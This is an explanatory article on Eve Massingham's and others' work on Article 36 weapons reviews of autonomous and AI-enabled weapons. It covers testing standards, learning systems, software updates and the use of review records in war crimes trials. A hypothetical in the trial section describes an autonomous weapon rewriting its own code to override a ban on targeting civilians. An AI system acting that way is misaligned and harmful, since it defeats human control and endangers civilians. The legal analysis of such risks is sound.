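# Eve Massingham on legal reviews of autonomous and AI-enabled weapons

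## The duty to review new weapons and Massingham's work on it

Eve Massingham is an Australian scholar of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight a war and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. Some of her writing concerns weapons reviews, in which a state works out whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires these reviews. Lawyers have lately taken more interest in this duty because of autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

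Massingham has spent most of her career in the Red Cross movement. According to the University of Queensland's *Dr Eve Massingham*, she advised the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes IHL, in East Africa from 2016 to 2018, worked in its arms unit in 2022 and 2023, and rejoined the Australian Red Cross's IHL team in late 2025. From September 2019 to August 2022 she was a senior research fellow at the university's law school, where she studied how the law constrains or enables autonomous functions in military systems. The Australian Government funded her research group through the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems, as the Lowy Institute's *Eve Massingham* discloses, but her longest account of Article 36 predates that funding.

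That account is in her doctoral thesis, *The obligation to respect and to ensure respect in all circumstances* (2016), which assesses Australia's record on weapons law, often critically, against a general promise that states make in the Geneva Conventions. She returned to the theme in a 2021 chapter, *Weapons and the obligation to ensure respect for IHL*. The third work is a chapter with Simon McKenzie, "Testing knowledge" (2021, though the University of Queensland dates it 2022), on using review records as evidence in war crimes trials. Reviews are a small part of her work. Most of her other work on autonomy deals with aircraft, radio communication and military command. She mostly reports what other lawyers have said about the details of Article 36.

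### Article 36, clause by clause

The idea of checking new weapons against the law is older than the article. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the states that gave up small explosive projectiles also agreed to come to an understanding about future inventions. Massingham calls this a predecessor "of sorts". In the negotiations of the 1970s, she recounts, some states would not accept the Protocol without a review clause, while others thought the clause implied disarmament, which was outside the scope of the talks. A proposal for a committee of states to consider the legality of new weapons fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons. It may keep its findings secret, they do not bind other states, and there is no agreed format for the review.

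When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "means" of warfare or "method" of warfare, it must determine whether its use would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state. The drafters left the key terms undefined. The fullest recent attempt to define them is *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, by the British international lawyer Russell Buchan (2026).

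On his reading, the duty starts early and becomes more demanding. *Study* includes research that a state pays a company or university to do, and a fairly light review is enough at that stage. *Development* usually calls for a closer one. *Acquisition* means buying the weapon or otherwise getting it from someone else, and the buyer cannot rely on the legal opinion of the seller or of another government. Lawand (2006) is firm on this in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, which she wrote for the ICRC. *Adoption*, or entry into service, also needs a review, although it may be quicker if the weapon passed one at an earlier stage.

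According to Lawand, a weapon of an old design counts as "new" for a state acquiring it for the first time. A state must also review a weapon again after a modification, or after joining a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality. Buchan would limit repeat reviews to material changes. In his example, making a drone lighter so that it burns less fuel would not require a second review, but altering defensive network software to pursue an enemy onto the enemy's own systems would.

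A *weapon* is, roughly, an instrument for committing acts of violence against an adversary, including any parts integral to its working. Buchan counts all of Israel's Iron Dome air defence system as one weapon system because it carries out a continuous process from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. *Means* of warfare includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He puts Lavender in this category. Israel used this software to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets in the war that began in 2023. He thinks Article 36 covers Lavender even though people made the final decision to strike. Navigation software falls outside the article. A *method* is a general way of using weapons, such as attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones, rather than a particular unit's tactics. The classification matters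 in practice because the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" means that a review can approve a weapon with conditions. Poison is unlawful in all circumstances, but in Buchan's example a reviewer could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use only against structures or vehicles with nobody in or near them. Because soldiers can misuse almost anything, as Lawand notes, the reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to consider every possible misuse.

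The review covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law as well as IHL. Lawand and Buchan disagree about how reviewers should use the Martens clause. Under this 1899 provision, people whom no treaty protects are still protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawand would have reviewers test a weapon directly against those standards where no other rule covers it. Buchan replies that state practice does not support this, and that the clause only helps in interpreting other rules. On Lawand's view, but not Buchan's, public revulsion against machines that kill people could by itself cause an autonomous weapon to fail review. Massingham includes the clause when she summarises earlier guidance on reviews, but leaves it out of the shorter list of criteria that she later applies to autonomous weapons,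 without explaining why.

### Which states owe the duty

Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not parties, so whether the same duty binds them depends largely on whether it exists in customary law, the unwritten law that arises from general practice that states follow as a matter of obligation.

Lawand thinks the duty arguably binds even states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, because states may not use illegal weapons, and a state that takes this seriously has to find out whether its new weapons are illegal. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, makes the same argument in nearly the same words, so it is hardly independent support. Massingham reports that scholars have argued for a customary duty, and adds that such a duty would arguably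 extend to civil wars, which the Protocol does not cover. For this extension she cites the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's statement that what is inhumane in wars between states is also inhumane in civil strife. That statement is a good reason to think the same weapons are unlawful in both kinds of war, but a weaker reason to think states must follow the same review procedure beforehand.

A customary duty identical to Article 36 is hard to establish from state practice. Buchan explains that when nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently. Courts sometimes treat very wide membership as evidence in itself, but he cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, which suggests that most parties ignore the obligation they signed. The positions of states outside the Protocol do not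 help establish a customary duty either. The United States set up its review programme in 1974, three years before the Protocol, but it describes reviews as policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects custom. Israel praises reviews as the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons but does not call them obligatory.

A more promising argument rests on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake to "respect" and "ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. Every state has ratified them. The ICRC holds that a duty to review new weapons follows from this undertaking, and Buchan partly agrees, because a state can hardly keep unlawful weapons away from its own troops without checking. But the resulting duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It requires a check before the weapon reaches the battlefield, but not at the study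 stage, and only for compliance with IHL. If that is right, the United States has a legal duty to review an autonomous weapon before fielding it, whatever it says about policy, but no duty to do so while engineers are still exploring the design.

### Common Article 1 and good faith

Massingham's thesis centres on Common Article 1, which is why she treats reviews as more than a procurement formality. She reads it as requiring states to *respect* IHL by implementing its provisions in good faith, and to *ensure respect* for it by exercising due diligence about violations by others. Due diligence means doing what a state's capacity and influence reasonably allow. A rich and well-connected state like Australia must therefore do more than a poor one, and no checklist could set out in advance what any state must do.

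A party to the Protocol has promised to implement its provisions, including Article 36, so a party that never reviews its weapons is not implementing the Protocol in good faith. Massingham also cites the American military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who went further. In his view, good faith already required parties to the older treaties on the conduct of war to make sure that their weapons complied, and Article 36 merely put this duty in writing.

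In her thesis, Massingham calls Article 36 a key element of the "ensure respect" obligation where weapons are concerned. But she defines that obligation by reference to other parties' violations, and a state that reviews its own missile is checking its own conduct, so on her definitions the review belongs more naturally under "respect". Massingham and McConnachie (2020), in *Ensuring Respect for International Humanitarian Law*, mostly resolve this difficulty by describing "ensure respect" as arguably having an internal side as well as an external one. A state that polices its own armed forces fits under the internal side.

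For a state already bound by Article 36, the internal side adds little beyond a reminder to carry out its reviews properly, but the external side adds more. Massingham argues that states should consider the legality of the weapons they export, and that Australia should promote compliance with Article 36 by others. In the abstract of her 2021 chapter, she likewise presents advocacy for the basic weapons rules as a step states can and do take to ensure respect. The external side is also the most contested part of Common Article 1. Massingham cites two older authorities who opposed her view, Frits Kalshoven and Hans-Peter Gasser, who doubted in the 1990s that it created a legal duty to act on other states' violations. She answers that the law has developed since. Even if they were right, her case for reviewing one's own weapons would survive, because it needs only the duty to respect.

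### Rules about weapons and rules about attacks

What does the reviewer measure a weapon against? In a podcast episode, Law and the Future of War's *The Basics of the Weapons Law in Armed Conflict*, Massingham discusses two kinds of rule: bans on specific weapons, and general prohibitions on weapons with certain effects. The thesis turns these into four criteria, drawn from Lawand and from the former Royal Air Force lawyer William Boothby:

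- Does a treaty specifically regulate the weapon? Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, for instance, and lasers designed to blind.
- Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate? Lawand gives two ways of failing: nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.
- Does it inherently cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering? This rule protects combatants. Many states apply it by weighing the expected injury against the military purpose, though they differ on the method.
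- Does it inherently cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?

The word "inherently" matters because a lawful weapon can be used unlawfully. If someone shoots at a crowd with a rifle, the attack is a crime, but the rifle is still a lawful weapon. Three further rules govern attacks. *Distinction* requires an attacker to aim at military objectives and spare civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. *Precautions* require the attacker to do everything feasible to reduce that harm. All three depend on the circumstances of the attack, which a reviewer cannot know years in advance. In an example that Buchan borrows, a soldier who fires blindly into a wood because she hears rustling probably breaks the law, while one who fires after intelligence reports of an ambush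 there probably does not.

Even for ordinary weapons, the separation is imperfect. A reviewer can see in advance that a shell with a very wide blast radius may be impossible to use lawfully against a target in a town. Lawand therefore says reviewers should consider the attack rules as far as a weapon's characteristics and foreseeable effects permit, and write conditions into the approval.

Autonomy makes the overlap much larger. Massingham finds that most of her criteria raise no particular problem for autonomous weapons. No treaty dealt specifically with them when she wrote, and an autonomous launcher causes no more suffering or pollution than the munition it fires. The remaining criterion is whether the weapon is indiscriminate. She allows that there may be many circumstances in which an autonomous weapon can tell targets apart, which makes it hard to condemn the whole class. She concludes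 that the real difficulty is whether these weapons can comply with the rule against indiscriminate attacks and then, "on subsequent analysis", with the rules of targeting, including proportionality.

Massingham contrasts autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones. A drone's operator decides what to hit and applies distinction and proportionality at the time, so the reviewer can leave those rules to the operator. With an autonomous weapon, programmers have to build in the ability to tell soldiers from civilians beforehand. How well the weapon does this is a characteristic of the product, like its range or blast radius, so the review has to cover it. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. If that vehicle breached distinction in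 a storm, the breach would have been predictable from its test results.

It is less clear how far the reviewer must then go into targeting law. Massingham's "subsequent analysis" could mean a later step of the same review or a separate judgement by the commander who deploys the weapon. The second reading is easier to defend for proportionality, since a target's military value can change quickly, but harder to defend for distinction if the weapon will tell military targets from civilians without human supervision.

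This was partly a question about the future in 2016, when Massingham wrote that fully autonomous fighting robots did not yet exist. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons with increasing autonomy as part of current conflicts. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, often under human supervision. They generally use them where there are no civilians, so the weapons have few chances to mistake a civilian for a soldier. The ICRC worries that the limits on where forces may use such weapons, and against what, are loosening.

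## What a review must establish about an autonomous weapon, and when to repeat it

As those limits loosen, reviewers have to find out more about how an autonomous weapon behaves. In *Weapons reviews, autonomous weapons systems, and the international criminal trial*, a short summary of their 2021 chapter, Massingham and McKenzie say a review should report a conventional weapon's range, effects and failure rate, among other things. For an autonomous weapon, they say the review should also report the data its makers used to program or teach it, its predictability and any evidence of self-learning, depending on how autonomous the weapon is.

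The conventional items help a reviewer apply the criteria in Massingham's thesis. The weapon's range shows how much of the surrounding area a stray round could reach. Data on its effects show what injuries it causes and whether its users can confine the blast to a military target. The failure rate matters partly because unexploded munitions can kill civilians long after a battle.

The training data show which objects and conditions the system has learned from. Buchan warns that a system trained on incomplete, artificial or biased data may act unpredictably in a new environment. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, consider a weapon that identifies people by face, posture or movement, and ask whether it could recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering.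 If the data contain no examples of surrender, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the weapon before anyone fires it.

*Predictability* is how far people can foresee, from the design and test results, what the system will do in given conditions. A system can be predictable without being reliable. Buchan's uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun is unreliable in bad weather but quite predictable, so a commander can keep it back in a storm. A weapon that fails once in fifty attacks for no known reason may fail less often overall, but it is much harder to write a useful condition on its use.

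*Evidence of self-learning* shows whether the weapon will stay as it was during the tests. If it changes, all the other findings may become outdated.

### Lawful use by people

Massingham and McKenzie hold that the reviewer should ask whether human operators can use a machine in compliance with the law, not whether the machine itself can "apply" the law, because people decide to use weapons and remain responsible for what happens. For example, a ship's gun that fires automatically at anything approaching at the speed of a missile cannot recognise a civilian, so it cannot apply the principle of distinction. Its crew can still use it lawfully on the open sea with no civilian craft in range.

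Massingham's emphasis was slightly different in her thesis, where she wrote that programmers would have to build in the ability to tell soldiers from civilians. On the later view, operators can make some of that distinction themselves by choosing where and when to use the weapon. States have since adopted similar language. In 2023, a UN expert group agreed that reviews must seek to assess whether autonomous weapons "are capable of being used in conformity with" IHL, and should consider their technical performance, intended use, tasks and types of target. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, reproduces the group's conclusions in *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*.

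Damian Copeland, a colonel and lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, proposes an approach that needs much the same tests as Massingham and McKenzie's, though he words the question differently. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), he writes that a review must analyse whether a system designed to perform targeting functions can do so in compliance with the targeting rules, which sounds like the question Massingham and McKenzie reject. The tests are similar because an operator who leaves the choice of target to a machine can comply with the law only if the machine chooses well enough. Copeland also has the reviewer decide how much human control the weapon needs. The main advantage of Massingham and McKenzie's wording is that, after a poor test score, the reviewer must still consider whether closer supervision or a narrower area of use would make up for it.

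### Why testing is hard

Massingham and McKenzie call for rigorous testing, but their summary does not explain how to do it. Other authors have written more about the difficulties of such testing.

An artillery shell behaves in much the same way each time a crew fires it with the same charge at the same angle, and a reviewer can use physics to predict roughly how a change of wind will affect it. An autonomous weapon responds to whatever its sensors detect, and no two scenes are quite alike. Its components also interact, and Conn and colleagues describe how an error in one can spread to others, which makes the original cause hard to trace.

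Developers also cannot always explain why a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, produces a particular result. Buchan points out that even if such a system distinguishes combatants from civilians very well in tests, this may be "more luck than judgement". Goussac and Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), say that without an explanation it can be difficult, if not impossible, to assess a system's reliability. "Impossible" seems too strong for a weapon that will operate only in conditions like those of its tests, because many good results in those conditions are evidence of reliability even if nobody understands the mechanism. The lack of an explanation is most harmful when the reviewer has to judge what the weapon will do in untested conditions.

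Many such conditions arise in war, some of them created deliberately. In an example from Buchan, an attacker alters the look of a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle. Copeland therefore proposes testing each targeting function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. These tests may show that the weapon can perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has published a catalogue of such situations that testers can use, the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), caution that simulations that replicate reality are particularly hard to build. The manufacturer may also hold the best performance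 data, and Goussac and Liivoja report that contracts and trade secrets can prevent the state from obtaining it.

An invented example shows how much testing even a modest claim requires. Suppose an army wants a drone that finds and attacks tanks without further human action. Testers run 300 independent trials, each with a civilian vehicle in view, and the drone never attacks one. If it had a true failure rate of 1%, meaning it attacked the civilian vehicle in 1% of such trials, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. At a rate just under that limit, a drone that encountered 1,000 civilian vehicles would attack nearly ten of them on average. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

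The result also holds only for conditions like those of the trials. If 270 trials took place in sunshine and 30 in rain, the limit for rain alone is nearly 10%. If the same lorry appeared every time, the trials were hardly independent, and the testers have learned mainly about that lorry.

IHL does not set a maximum failure rate. Under Copeland's approach, the reviewer identifies the standard of compliance for each function. One possible standard is the performance of a trained soldier doing the same job, which the army would first have to measure.

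If the technical experts cannot show that a system is predictable, explainable and secure, Buchan would have the reviewer impose strict conditions, such as using the weapon only for defence, only in stable environments or only under direct human control. If such conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise see reviews as a way to restrict a weapon where it cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with IHL. On this approach, poor predictability limits where an army may use a particular weapon but does not count against autonomous weapons as a class.

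### From first designs to the battlefield

Massingham and McKenzie's summary covers the contents of a review but includes no timetable for repeating it. The detailed proposals for repeated review come from others. Buchan cites *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (2022), by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, among the works that favour review throughout a weapon's life. Copeland later divided the work into "informative", "determinative" and "governance" stages.

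In the informative stage, lawyers tell the designers what the law will require. For the invented drone, they might say that it must hold its fire when it cannot classify a vehicle. Engineers can build in this requirement more easily at the start than after the design is finished.

At the determinative stage, the reviewer decides whether the weapon is lawful, before anyone uses it in armed conflict. The reviewer asks the usual questions about treaty bans and inherent effects, and also carries out what Copeland calls a functional review of the software. For each function that the targeting rules govern, the reviewer identifies the rules and the standard of compliance, describes where the weapon will operate and obtains the performance data. The reviewer then assesses the legal risk, decides on the level of human control and confirms who is responsible.

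An army should carry out the legal review before it buys the weapon, but an AI-enabled weapon may have no single moment of purchase. Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring some of these systems to buying a service, because the software has to keep changing to remain safe and effective.

Before each new kind of use, someone also has to check whether the weapon's approval covers it. If the drone was approved for open country in daylight, for example, that approval does not cover a town at night. At a 2023 meeting in Sydney, experts from governments, universities and industry said that users and their legal advisers should know the conditions for which reviewers had assessed a weapon, so that they can tell whether they need a further review or only ordinary legal advice about an operation. The line between the two is not clear, and Sanders and Cavdarski list it among the meeting's "key challenges"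 in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024).

In the governance stage, the state monitors the weapon in service. Conn and colleagues propose that developers keep a record of every autonomous capability in a system, with its components, intended uses and known risks, and update it if the intended use changes. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, suggested that new evidence of harm should trigger a further review. Under that proposal, the state would have to review the drone again after a series of attacks on civilian vehicles, even if nobody had changed its software.

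### Weapons that learn in the field

Monitoring is harder if the software changes by itself. If engineers freeze a system after training, the reviewer has a fixed version to test, and it changes only when somebody installs an update. If they let it keep learning from new data in service, it may gradually become different from the weapon that passed review, without anyone deciding to change it. Vestner and Borgesano say states must apply greater diligence to such systems because nobody can be sure what they will learn.

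Inspecting a learning weapon every few months only partly serves Article 36's purpose of keeping unlawful weapons off the battlefield, because between inspections the weapon could fight for weeks in a way that nobody had reviewed. It would be better for each review to cover both what the weapon does now and what it could reasonably learn before the next review. This depends on engineers being able to limit what it learns. They might let a drone learn to aim ahead of a moving tank, but not to fire closer to civilians than the original review assumed. Boothby similarly would accept a system that learns to recognise civilians better, but not one that can loosen constraints that reflect targeting law.

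Each drone in a large fleet may also learn something different, so reviewers would have to examine the drones one by one or prevent them from learning separately. The 300 successful trials are stronger evidence about the version that flew than about later versions. Massingham and McKenzie require evidence of self-learning, but the idea of matching the review schedule to what a weapon can learn is not theirs.

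### Tanks covered in tyres

People can also change a frozen system quickly. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. Engineers respond with a software update. Since the enemy will soon try something else, such updates may have to arrive within hours. Does the updated weapon count as "new" and therefore need another legal review?

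The update is meant to help the weapon hit tanks, which are lawful targets. The legal risk is that the weapon may now also attack a farm lorry loaded with tyres.

Under the US Army's rule, modifying a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. An army lawyer reading the rule hastily could say that retraining an anti-tank weapon on new enemy tactics does not meet this test, because its intended use is still to destroy tanks. McKee and Colclough leave the question open, but urge the Army to consider when such retraining should require a new review.

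Buchan's test is material change, and he rejects the view that AI weapons need continuous review throughout their lives. He does not discuss the tyre update, but it changes what the weapon recognises as a tank. That bears directly on distinction, so the update is much more serious than his example of making a drone lighter. Vestner and Borgesano borrow their test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under this test, "significant changes" require a new review, while "minor changes" that do not affect operational effects do not. They admit that the boundary is hard to draw, but the tyre update seems significant because its purpose is to make the weapon attack vehicles that it previously did not attack.

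The word "new" matters less to Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, because in their view review continues while the weapon is in service. Goussac and Liivoja also warn against being too "legalistic" about the word. They point to Copeland's method, which is to ask which of a system's functions the law regulates. Target recognition is clearly one of those functions.

So nearly all of these approaches would require some check on the tyre update. Buchan's threshold spares reviewers from examining trivial software patches. But if an army makes material changes to its weapons' target recognition every week, his approach will in practice come close to the continuous review he rejects.

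The remaining problem is who could do a review in a few hours. McKee and Colclough call the Army's centralised process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with changes at the front. They suggest letting lawyers in the units do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters review the basic system while legal staff in the theatre of war review modifications to it. They also propose a central board that could fast-track urgent cases, perhaps using AI to help sort them. Vestner and Borgesano note that in cyber operations a review by the commander's legal advisers may be enough. Buchan is more doubtful. He says commanders and their legal advisers can carry out reviews in principle, but with AI they may lack the technical knowledge or be unable to reach the experts who have it.

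Having headquarters review the basic system is the most promising of these proposals, provided that the original review also sets the tests every update must pass. Staff in the theatre could then rerun the drone's earlier trials in simulation and add some civilian vehicles carrying tyres, though the results would be only as good as the simulation. A few hours might be enough for the simulated trials, but not for another 300 real flights.

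### Guidance still to come

International guidance does not yet settle when a changed weapon needs a new review. The Sydney meeting produced 30 "elements of possible good practice", but Sanders and Cavdarski called the list "nascent" and listed which modifications require a further review among the key challenges. A second meeting followed in Sydney in 2024. At a third, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Goussac and Liivoja announced in 2025 that they, Copeland, Sanders and two other lawyers would publish *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, but a final version does not seem to have appeared.

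The ICRC has taken much longer to update its 2006 guide, which Lawand wrote. In 2016 it said that it was updating the guide in consultation with states, and in 2019 The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* described the update as "on the way". There is still no sign of a new edition, and Buchan relied on the 2006 text in 2026. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) is a position paper that builds on its call for new binding rules, and does not replace the guide. The ICRC has at least taken up the problem of rapid modification. In April 2026 it brought legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts together in Kyiv to discuss how to review weapons that are no longer developed and modified in one central place, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School research programme.

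## How review records could serve in a war crimes trial

A state reviews a weapon before sending it to war, but the paperwork may matter again after an attack goes wrong. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians and a prosecutor wants to charge the officer who launched it. The prosecutor will have to show what that officer expected the weapon to do, and Massingham and McKenzie point out that the review may contain some of the evidence. They have in mind the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences under its 1998 treaty, the *Rome Statute*. Their argument has six steps:

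1. People decide to use weapons, and they cannot pass responsibility for the results to a machine.
2. To convict someone under the Statute, a prosecutor must generally prove that the accused meant to bring about the prohibited result or was "virtually certain" that it would happen. Recklessness, or knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is not enough.
3. Autonomy makes this harder to prove. An operator may not have been virtually certain that the weapon would attack civilians, especially if it had rewritten its own code and overridden a ban on targeting them.
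4. A commander needs confidence that a weapon can comply with IHL before using it, and a review generates information on which to base that confidence.
5. If the armed forces record who received this information, investigators can work out what a particular commander or operator knew.
6. Reviews and records of who received their findings therefore help to show whether the user had the intent that the crime requires.

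The argument is sound but limited, because proof of what a user knew helps a prosecutor only if that knowledge was incriminating, and the Statute sets a strict standard for what counts.

### Intent and knowledge

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, "unless otherwise provided", a person is guilty only if he or she committed the material elements of the crime "with intent and knowledge". A person intends conduct if he or she means to engage in it, and intends a consequence if he or she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way. In the trial of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the judges held that awareness of a future consequence required "virtual certainty" (McDougall 2019, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*).

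How a review record could be used at trial depends on the charge. The crime of attacking civilians requires that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack, but not that anyone died. The American military lawyer Geoffrey Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, calls this a conduct crime because the court judges the decision to attack, not its outcome. Photographs of dead civilians may raise suspicion, but they rarely prove what the attacker believed beforehand. A document from before the attack, such as a review, is therefore more useful than it might seem.

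Wilful killing, which the Statute calls murder when it happens in a civil war, does require a death, and the accused must have known the facts that gave the victim legal protection. A third crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage.

The words "unless otherwise provided" allow for other standards. McDougall mentions the crime of using child soldiers, which has a lower mental threshold but little relevance to autonomous weapons. Some lawyers argue that the crime of attacking civilians also has its own standard, and that "intentionally" there covers *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law term for foreseeing a harm and accepting it. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) write in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the question is still in dispute. If courts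 accepted this view, it might not lead to many more convictions. Bo concluded in 2021 that in most cases where people and machines share targeting, even the lower standard could go unmet, because autonomy changes what the people involved perceive and understand. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises her article.

Massingham and McKenzie also write that there is "no international criminal liability for recklessness". This is fair as a general rule at the ICC but too broad for international law as a whole. Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully" if death or injury results. The ICRC, in its commentary, interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, as did the Yugoslavia tribunal, though Bo and colleagues note that this interpretation is still debated. National law may also punish recklessness. A review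 record too weak to convict an officer at the ICC could therefore be enough in a national court.

### Commanders under Article 28

Article 28 of the Statute sets a lower standard for commanders. A military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his or her effective command and control if the commander knew, or "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or bring those responsible to justice. The test is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes.

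Review findings look like good evidence of what a commander should have known. Bo and colleagues report that Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have suggested a commander could be negligent for failing to install a software update known to make the weapon more accurate. But Article 28 applies to crimes that subordinates commit. If a drone's operator honestly expected it to attack soldiers, the operator committed no crime, so there was none for the commander to prevent. Some scholars would treat the drone as the subordinate. Others object that a crime requires a guilty mind, which a machine does not have. The objection seems right on the text of the Statute, which gives the ICC jurisdiction only over "natural persons".

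McDougall adds that changing the rule to cover machines would achieve little. If a commander has done something seriously wrong, a prosecutor can probably charge the commander as a perpetrator anyway. If not, even the "should have known" standard may be too hard to meet when the weapon was expected to comply with the law.

### An invented example: a 2% error rate

In an invented example, a review records a 2% chance that a weapon will mistake a civilian for a target and attack in any one engagement. An operator who has read the review launches the weapon once, and it kills a farmer. The operator knew there was a small risk of such a mistake, but was far from virtually certain that a civilian would die.

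Now suppose a commander who has read the same review authorises 200 uses, with one engagement in each. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and the expected number is four. Is the commander virtually certain of killing a civilian?

The defence could begin by challenging the arithmetic, because errors are often not independent. If the weapon tends to mistake a particular farm tool for a rifle, its errors will cluster where farmers carry that tool, and it may make none elsewhere. In the extreme case where all 200 uses succeed or fail together, the chance of any error is still 2%.

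Even if the 98% figure is right, the two sides will disagree about what the commander has to be certain of. A prosecutor would say that the criminal act was authorising the whole series, and that at least one civilian death was bound to follow in the ordinary course of events. The prosecutor would argue that it should not matter that the commander did not know who would die, just as someone who blows up a crowded train is a murderer without knowing the passengers' names.

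But the train bomber knows that the passengers are civilians, whereas the commander believes that each person the weapon attacks is probably a lawful target. For wilful killing, the accused must have known the facts that protected the victim. Under Article 32 of the Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the mental element of the crime. The commander therefore has this defence for the farmer's death, however many other attacks he or she approved.

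The defence's argument is stronger. Any general planning a long campaign with ordinary weapons also knows that some shells will land in the wrong place and that some frightened soldiers will shoot civilians by mistake. If adding up small risks amounted to murder, the general would be guilty simply for putting the plan into effect. McDougall reports that some writers make a similar comparison, seeing little difference between an unpredictable autonomous weapon and a conventional one with a known failure rate.

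The total helps the prosecution even less on the charge of attacking civilians. The judges in *Katanga* treated making civilians the object of an attack as conduct, so the accused must have meant to do it. A commander who knows that about four attacks out of 200 will go wrong does not mean to attack civilians in any of them. On the charge of causing excessive harm, the prosecutor would have to treat the 200 uses as one attack, then show that about four expected deaths were clearly excessive compared with everything the series was meant to achieve.

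A more detailed review could change the result. If an officer reads in the same document that the weapon cannot tell fighters from bystanders in a crowd and still sends the weapon into a busy market, the officer knows that most of the people it attacks there will be civilians. In a similar case, McDougall sees "a good chance" of a conviction for wilful killing or murder. She also thinks a conviction likely if a programming error made a weapon attack indiscriminately and the person in charge kept using it after the error became apparent. An overall error rate of 2% can hide a condition in which the weapon performs very badly, so a review that gives separate error rates for separate conditions is both better evidence and more useful to commanders.

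A court that accepts recklessness as grounds for conviction would mainly have to decide whether the 2% risk was justified. Using the weapon looks like the careful choice if trained soldiers in the same position would make the mistake 5% of the time, but the commander would find it much harder to justify if they would make it only 0.1% of the time. McDougall doubts that a careful user of a well-tested weapon would be guilty even by this standard.

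### Records that acquit

Massingham and McKenzie accept that review records may show either that a user complied with IHL or that they violated it. The defence will probably use the records more often than the prosecution. A weapon that nearly always attacked civilians should not pass a review, so the records of approved weapons will mostly describe small risks. An officer who used an approved weapon within the conditions of its approval can produce the record and truthfully say that the experts had expected it to work.

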